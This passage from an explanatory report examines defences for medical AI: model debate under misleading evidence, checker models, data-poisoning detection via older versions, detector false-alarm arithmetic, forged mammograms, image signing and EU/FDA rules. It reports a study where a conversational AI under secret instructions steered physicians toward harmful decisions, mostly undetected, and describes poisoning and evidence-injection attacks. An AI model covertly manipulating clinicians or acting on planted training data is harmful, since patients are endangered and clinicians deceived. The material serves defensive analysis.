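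The researchers tested a debate between three models, GPT-5.6-luna, DeepSeek-R1-14B and Phi-4. All three had answered the questions correctly before the attack, and all three saw the misleading sentence. The researchers chose the cases so that the team's answer was right in half of them before the debate. After the debate, the team's error rate on medical questions was 60.7%, up from 50.0%. Debate turned 26.8% of the right decisions into wrong ones and corrected only 5.4% of the wrong ones.

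Hu's group suggests that the models reinforced each other's reading of the same sentence without adding independent evidence. Debate also encourages the models to resolve the disagreements that a referral rule depends on. A hospital could compare the models' answers before the debate, but the published results don't show how many attacked cases such a rule would have referred.

Simple voting can also do worse than a single model. Suppose five models each choose an altered guideline with a probability of 63.3%, the average when it came first. If they err independently, the majority chooses it 74% of the time. All five choose it only 10% of the time, so a rule that refers every case where the models disagree would catch most of these errors. In practice, all five would probably choose it more often than that, because all 21 models in the study shared the preference for the first option. The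 rule would also refer many cases where the genuine guideline came first, because the same five models would still disagree in 62% of them.

Another proposal is to have a second model check the answer. Shin and colleagues suggest an independent checker that sends any discrepancy to an expert, but they tested a model only as a grader, not the full arrangement. Hu's group had GPT-5.6-luna check evidence containing a sentence added by an attack, using attacks that had already succeeded against it on medical questions. In 83.1% of these cases, it rated the added sentence as supported by the source and also failed to identify it as the addition. It raised a false alarm on 25.6% of untampered inputs. GPT-5.6-luna had also written the added sentences, so a different checker might do better.

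*Leveraging imperfection with MEDLEY* (Abtahi, Astaraki and Seoane, 2026) proposes showing the panel's disagreement to the clinician instead of forcing a consensus. Its demonstrator sends a written case to more than 30 language models and groups their diagnoses. Those suggested by at least 30% of the models are "primary", those suggested by 10% to 29% are "alternative", and the rest are "minority". In one invented case, a man of Middle Eastern origin has chest pain, fatigue and intermittent fever. Four models each suggest a different diagnosis, and only one suggests familial Mediterranean fever, an inherited disease that a majority vote would have hidden.

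This display could help after an attack if some models resist it. If misleading evidence fools 20 of 30 models, the right diagnosis from the other ten still appears as primary. If it fools 28, the right diagnosis appears as a minority view, possibly alongside diagnoses that other models made up, and the clinician has to recognise it. Abtahi and his co-authors describe MEDLEY as a concept, not a validated clinical tool, and they haven't measured whether it detects attacks. As of October 2026, there appears to be no published test of how often a panel of different medical language models disagrees, with or without tampered evidence.

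### Watching for poisoned training data

Attackers can also tamper with a model before a hospital starts using it. In data poisoning, they add examples to the training data that teach the model to err under certain conditions, such as for one group of patients. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, 2026) reviews experiments in which 100 to 500 poisoned examples were enough for an attack to work, even in very large datasets. In a hypothetical case from the article, an insider adds about 250 images to a training set of a million (0.025%), and a radiology model begins to miss early lung cancers.

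The article proposes treating disagreement between models as a warning sign of poisoning. A hospital would run the current model alongside its two previous versions and models from other vendors, and radiologists would look for a pattern in the cases where the new version differs from the old ones. This is sounder than relying on a panel given the same false guideline, because a version from before the poisoning wouldn't have learned from the poisoned images. It also doesn't require anyone to find those images.

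Nobody has validated the idea, though, and the article labels all its proposed configurations theoretical. The older versions help only if they predate the attack. The article estimates that poisoning often goes unnoticed for 6 to 12 months, so if a hospital updates its model every three months, all three versions could be poisoned. Models from different vendors could be poisoned too if they were built on the same poisoned foundation model. Ordinary updates also change diagnoses, sometimes for the better, and the radiologists would have to distinguish those changes from the effects of poisoning.

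## What is an alarm worth in a hospital?

When a detector flags a scan, a clinician has to stop and read it. Whether this is worth the clinician's time depends on how often flagged scans are wrong and whether the clinician can correct them. Detection rates and false alarm rates alone aren't enough to judge this, because it also depends on how many scans attackers alter.

### Three hundred false alarms for each attack

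The noise-based detector in *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* caught 94.8% of altered radiology images on average, with false alarms on 3.0% of untampered ones. These are favourable figures, since the attacks ignored the detector. If attackers alter a share π of all scans, and the detector has a detection rate *d* and a false alarm rate *f*, the share of alarms that are real is

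$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d+(1-\pi)f}.$$

Nobody knows π for any hospital. The table works through a million scans at two assumed values.

| | 1 scan in 10,000 altered | 1 scan in 100 altered |
|---|---|---|
| Altered scans | 100 | 10,000 |
| Altered scans caught | 95 | 9,480 |
| Untampered scans flagged | 29,997 | 29,700 |
| False alarms per attack caught | 316 | 3.1 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 0.3% | 24% |

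If a radiologist needs five minutes to check a flagged scan, catching one attack with the same detector takes 26 hours of reading at the lower attack rate and 21 minutes at the higher one. No attack on a clinical system has been verified so far, so even the lower rate, 1 in 10,000, may be far too high. At one in a million, the hospital would check more than 31,000 untampered scans for each attack it caught.

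Attackers wouldn't be spread evenly across clinics, though, so an insurer could count the alarms for each clinic, much as USAD tests scans in batches. Suppose a clinic submits 1,000 photographs. If all are genuine, the detector should flag about 30, give or take about five. If the clinic has altered 50 of them, it should flag about 76. No single alarm would prove much, but the total would stand out. An unusual camera could also raise the total this way.

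### Choosing the threshold

A stricter threshold saves reading time but misses more attacks. The published results don't show the whole trade-off for this detector, so the next table models the suspicion scores of untampered and altered scans as two bell curves of equal width, placed to match the rates above. Real scores may have longer tails, which would make the strict thresholds perform worse than shown.

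| False alarm rate | Attacks missed | Hours of checking untampered scans, per million scans | False alarms per attack caught, 1 in 10,000 altered | False alarms per attack caught, 1 in 100 altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 8,300 | 1,013 | 10 |
| 3% | 5% | 2,500 | 316 | 3.1 |
| 1% | 12% | 830 | 113 | 1.1 |
| 0.1% | 34% | 83 | 15 | 0.15 |
| 0.01% | 58% | 8 | 2.4 | 0.02 |

If a hospital loosened its alarm threshold so that the false alarm rate rose from 0.1% to 3%, it would spend about 2,400 more hours per million scans checking untampered ones. With 1 scan in 10,000 altered, it would catch 29 more attacks, or one for every 84 extra hours. With 1 in 100 altered, it would catch nearly 2,900 more, or one for every 50 extra minutes. Neither the vendor nor the hospital can choose the right threshold without knowing the attack rate. A stricter threshold also makes it easier for an adaptive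 attacker to evade detection.

Another way to reduce false alarms is to leave out scans on which the network is unsure. The researchers tried this with one chest X-ray network. When they kept only the 429 of 624 test images where the network's original output was within 0.2 of the correct label, the detection rate, counting failed attacks, rose from 86.1% to 98.0%, and false alarms fell from 3.0% to 1.8%. But someone would have to read the other 195 X-rays (31%), which would take far more time than checking the false alarms. The cut-off also depends on the correct diagnosis, which a hospital doesn't have when a scan arrives.

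### Paying for the alarm with ordinary errors

An alarm on an untampered scan, which the analysis above counts as wasted, is useful if the model has misread the scan. Such accidental errors are likely to be much more common than attacks.

In a test of Stanford's five-network monitor for brain bleeds, at least one network disagreed with the commercial product on 76.7% of the scans the product got wrong and 36.4% of those it got right. If those rates held for a product that errs on 5% of scans, the monitor would flag about 383 errors and 3,460 correct readings in 10,000 scans. That is nine unneeded checks for each error found, compared with 316 for each attack. A hospital might well accept nine. If the monitor also flagged the one altered scan among the 10,000, checking it would add almost no extra work.

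Not every detector brings this benefit. In the chest X-ray test above, the network misclassified 67 of the 624 untampered images. Subtracting one row of the published results from another suggests that the detector flagged only one or two of those 67, about 2%, compared with 3% of the images the network read correctly. This comparison is rough, because the subtraction assumes one threshold for all the rows and because the 67 errors are 11% of the images, while the researchers report a 6% error rate for this type of network elsewhere. Adding noise apparently did not help reveal ordinary mistakes. A hospital could therefore justify buying this detector only as protection against attacks, whereas an ensemble that refers doubtful cases could be useful even in a hospital that nobody ever attacks.

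The drawback is that nobody can tell from the alarm why it went off. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that a model's output can change unexpectedly for adversarial or non-adversarial reasons, involving the model, its input or its training data. An ensemble's members might disagree because of an attack, a new scanner, a rare tumour or a patient who moved during the scan.

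The cause of an alarm may not matter for the current patient, since the radiologist reads the scan either way, but it matters for later patients. After an ordinary error, the radiologist only needs to correct the report, whereas after an attack the hospital should keep the file, find out who handled it and recheck other scans from the same source. In the example above, a radiologist who assumed that every alarm was a hard case would be right more than 99.9% of the time and would have no reason to start an investigation. An attacker who floods the referral queue would benefit from the same assumption.

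### Can the clinician find what the model missed?

Referring a scan to a radiologist assumes that the radiologist will read it correctly. This is reasonable for the tiny perturbations in most of the earlier experiments, because the tumour is still visible and the radiologist should notice that the model's answer doesn't fit the image. Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021) make this point in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, then test a harder case, using alterations meant to deceive both the model and the radiologist.

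One study drew on 4,346 mammograms from 1,284 women at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center. It used two generative networks, one trained to add cancerous-looking tissue to images of healthy breasts and one trained to remove cancer from images that showed it. The diagnostic model had classified 363 of the 438 test images correctly. After the alterations, it misdiagnosed 251 of those 363 (69.1%). The errors covered 42 of the 44 images with cancer removed and 209 of the 319 with cancer added.

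A referral rule might not have helped. The model's diagnostic AUROC was 0.82 on the genuine images and 0.94 on the altered ones, when scored against the diagnosis each forgery was meant to show. It therefore separated fake cancers from fake healthy breasts better than it separated real ones. The researchers didn't report confidence scores or test an ensemble, but if an image contains a convincing picture of a tumour, there is no obvious reason for several good networks to disagree about it.

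Five breast-imaging specialists then marked each image in a mixed set of 218 genuine and 218 altered mammograms as real, not real or unsure. Their only training was to study 100 genuine images next to their altered versions and a map of the differences. They then judged 440 new images, half of them altered.

| Experience | Altered images identified, before → after training | Genuine images accepted, before → after training |
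|---|---|---|
| 14 years | 29% → 30% | 94% → 85% |
| 13 years | 51% → 65% | 65% → 49% |
| 12 years | 35% → 51% | 100% → 97% |
| 7 years | 71% → 70% | 94% → 95% |
| Under 1 year | 44% → 27% | 61% → 65% |

The training helped two readers spot forgeries, but one of them then rejected half of the genuine images. The least experienced reader got worse, and by the end she was, if anything, more likely to call a genuine mammogram fake than an altered one. Taking longer didn't help much either, as the two slowest readers were among the least accurate.

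The base-rate arithmetic also applies to people. Before training, the reader with seven years' experience identified 71% of the forgeries and did not accept 6% of the genuine images. If one mammogram in 10,000 were altered, she would doubt about 845 genuine ones for every forgery she found. She was also looking for forgeries, which radiologists don't normally do.

In other respects the test was harder than practice. The readers saw single images at reduced resolution, whereas a radiologist who can open last year's mammogram might well notice that a cancer has disappeared. Zhou and colleagues tested one diagnostic model on a small part of their data. They asked the five readers only whether each image was real, so the results don't show how many patients the readers would have misdiagnosed.

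A clinician can also go wrong by listening to the AI. *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence* (Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues, preprint posted 7 October 2026) describes a study of 225 physicians from 42 countries who worked in neurocritical care, the intensive care of brain injury and disease. An AI model advised them on a series of diagnosis and treatment decisions in anonymised cases from their field. Each physician used the same model under two sets of secret instructions, one to steer them towards correct options and the other towards harmful ones. Experts had agreed beforehand which options were correct and which were harmful.

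With the honest instructions, 2% of the targeted decisions were harmful and 83% were correct, compared with 49% and 25% with the misleading ones. Of the 225 physicians, 190 made at least one harmful decision under the misleading instructions, and 21 did under the honest ones. Among those 190 physicians, 141 reported nothing unusual about the AI, and only two physicians in the experiment suspected systematic steering. Experience did not clearly protect physicians from being misled.

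This experiment tested persuasion by a conversational system. Nobody altered an image, and the physicians received no alarm, so the 49% can't be used to predict how often a radiologist would misread an attacked scan. It does matter for how hospitals arrange referrals, because a radiologist who starts by reading a fluent explanation from a model that may be under attack no longer gives an independent second opinion. Having the radiologist commit to a reading before seeing the model's answer would avoid this, though the experiment didn't test it.

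### Signatures, access and logs

Several protections don't depend on the model's confidence. A scanner can compute a short fingerprint of each image file at capture and sign it with a secret key. Before the diagnostic model runs, the software recomputes the fingerprint and compares it with the signed one. Changing one pixel by one brightness level breaks the match, so neither a smaller perturbation nor knowledge of the model's parameters helps an attacker evade the check. This goes further than the stored hashes that Finlayson and his co-authors proposed, because an attacker who can replace the stored fingerprint still can't forge the signature without the key.

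The software would almost never flag an intact file, as detecting a rare event requires. But hospitals also alter files for innocent reasons, such as to compress or resize them. If these changes broke the signature on 0.1% of scans, and 1 scan in 10,000 were tampered with, there would be ten false alarms for every real one, which is tolerable and far fewer than 316.

Access control limits who can open the image archive and who can obtain the model's parameters. This makes attacks rarer and weakens some attackers by forcing them to work without the parameters. Logging helps against attackers who learn by trial and error, because they have to submit many nearly identical versions of one image, which a hospital has little reason to do.

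| Protection | Attacks it should stop or reveal | Attacks that get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Signed images | any change after capture | changes before signing; a stolen key |
| Access control | outsiders; theft of the model | staff and clinics with a right to submit images |
| Logging of repeated queries | trial and error on the hospital's own model | practice on a substitute model; queries spread over many accounts |
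| Uncertainty scores and detectors | attacks that leave the outputs looking unusual | adaptive attacks; convincing forgeries |

Signatures aren't enough against the dishonest clinic in the earlier fraud scenario, which owns the camera, is entitled to submit photographs, and may be able to alter a picture before it is signed. A detector adds protection here that the other defences lack. It also helps with ordinary errors, since a correctly signed scan can still be misread. Against an intruder who alters files in a hospital's archive, signing is a much stronger defence than a detector, and a hospital that can afford only one of the two should start with signing.

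The main US guidance on the subject, the FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), covers similar topics, with recommendations on authentication, authorisation, cryptography, code and data integrity, and event detection and logging.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act classes AI as "high-risk" if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the device needs an outside assessment before sale. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to withstand outsiders who exploit weaknesses to change how people use the system, what it outputs or how well it works. The technical solutions must include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for several kinds of attack, including adversarial examples and data poisoning.

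Article 15 doesn't name a test or set a perturbation budget, detection rate or false alarm rate. It also doesn't specify what the attacker in a test should know, so it doesn't expressly require testing against adaptive attacks. Providers must declare the system's accuracy in its instructions for use. They may achieve robustness through redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans, and an ensemble that refers doubtful cases might qualify. The Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks and ways of measuring accuracy and robustness, and these or technical standards could set more specific expectations.

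The duty doesn't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the start for AI in medical devices to 2 August 2028. The original date was 2 August 2027, according to the law firm Cooley. The stated reasons for the delay are that technical standards and the bodies that assess products weren't ready. None of the regulation's 47 recitals, which explain its purposes, mentions a test against adversarial inputs.

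Three provisions could narrow the duty further:

- If a manufacturer has already put a type of system on the market before the 2028 date, it can go on selling that type without meeting the new requirements, as long as it makes no significant change to the design. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.
- The Commission can limit the application of Article 15 where medical device law gives equal or better protection. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify where.
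- A separate proposal from December 2025 would make the device rules the primary framework for medical AI, according to Taylor Wessing (2026), another law firm.

The US FDA issued the current version of its cybersecurity guidance on 3 February 2026. It covers threat modelling, risk assessment and cybersecurity testing, among other things. But the guidance isn't binding, so it can't require anyone to test against adaptive attacks. Manufacturers of connected devices do have legal duties under section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. According to the guidance, these duties cover plans and procedures, processes that give reasonable assurance of cybersecurity, and an inventory of software components.

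Guidance written specifically for AI is at an earlier stage. The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) contains recommendations for managing AI-enabled devices from design to use and for the documents that manufacturers submit. In July 2026 it was still a draft, marked "Not for implementation". The FDA has put the final version on the B-list of its guidance plan.

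Neither the European article nor the American guidance expressly requires manufacturers to test a detector against adaptive attacks before selling it. A manufacturer could therefore present a detector with a 95% detection rate, measured only against attacks that weren't designed to evade it. A hospital that wants an adaptive test will have to ask for it in the purchase contract, along with the detector's false alarm rate on the hospital's own untampered scans.
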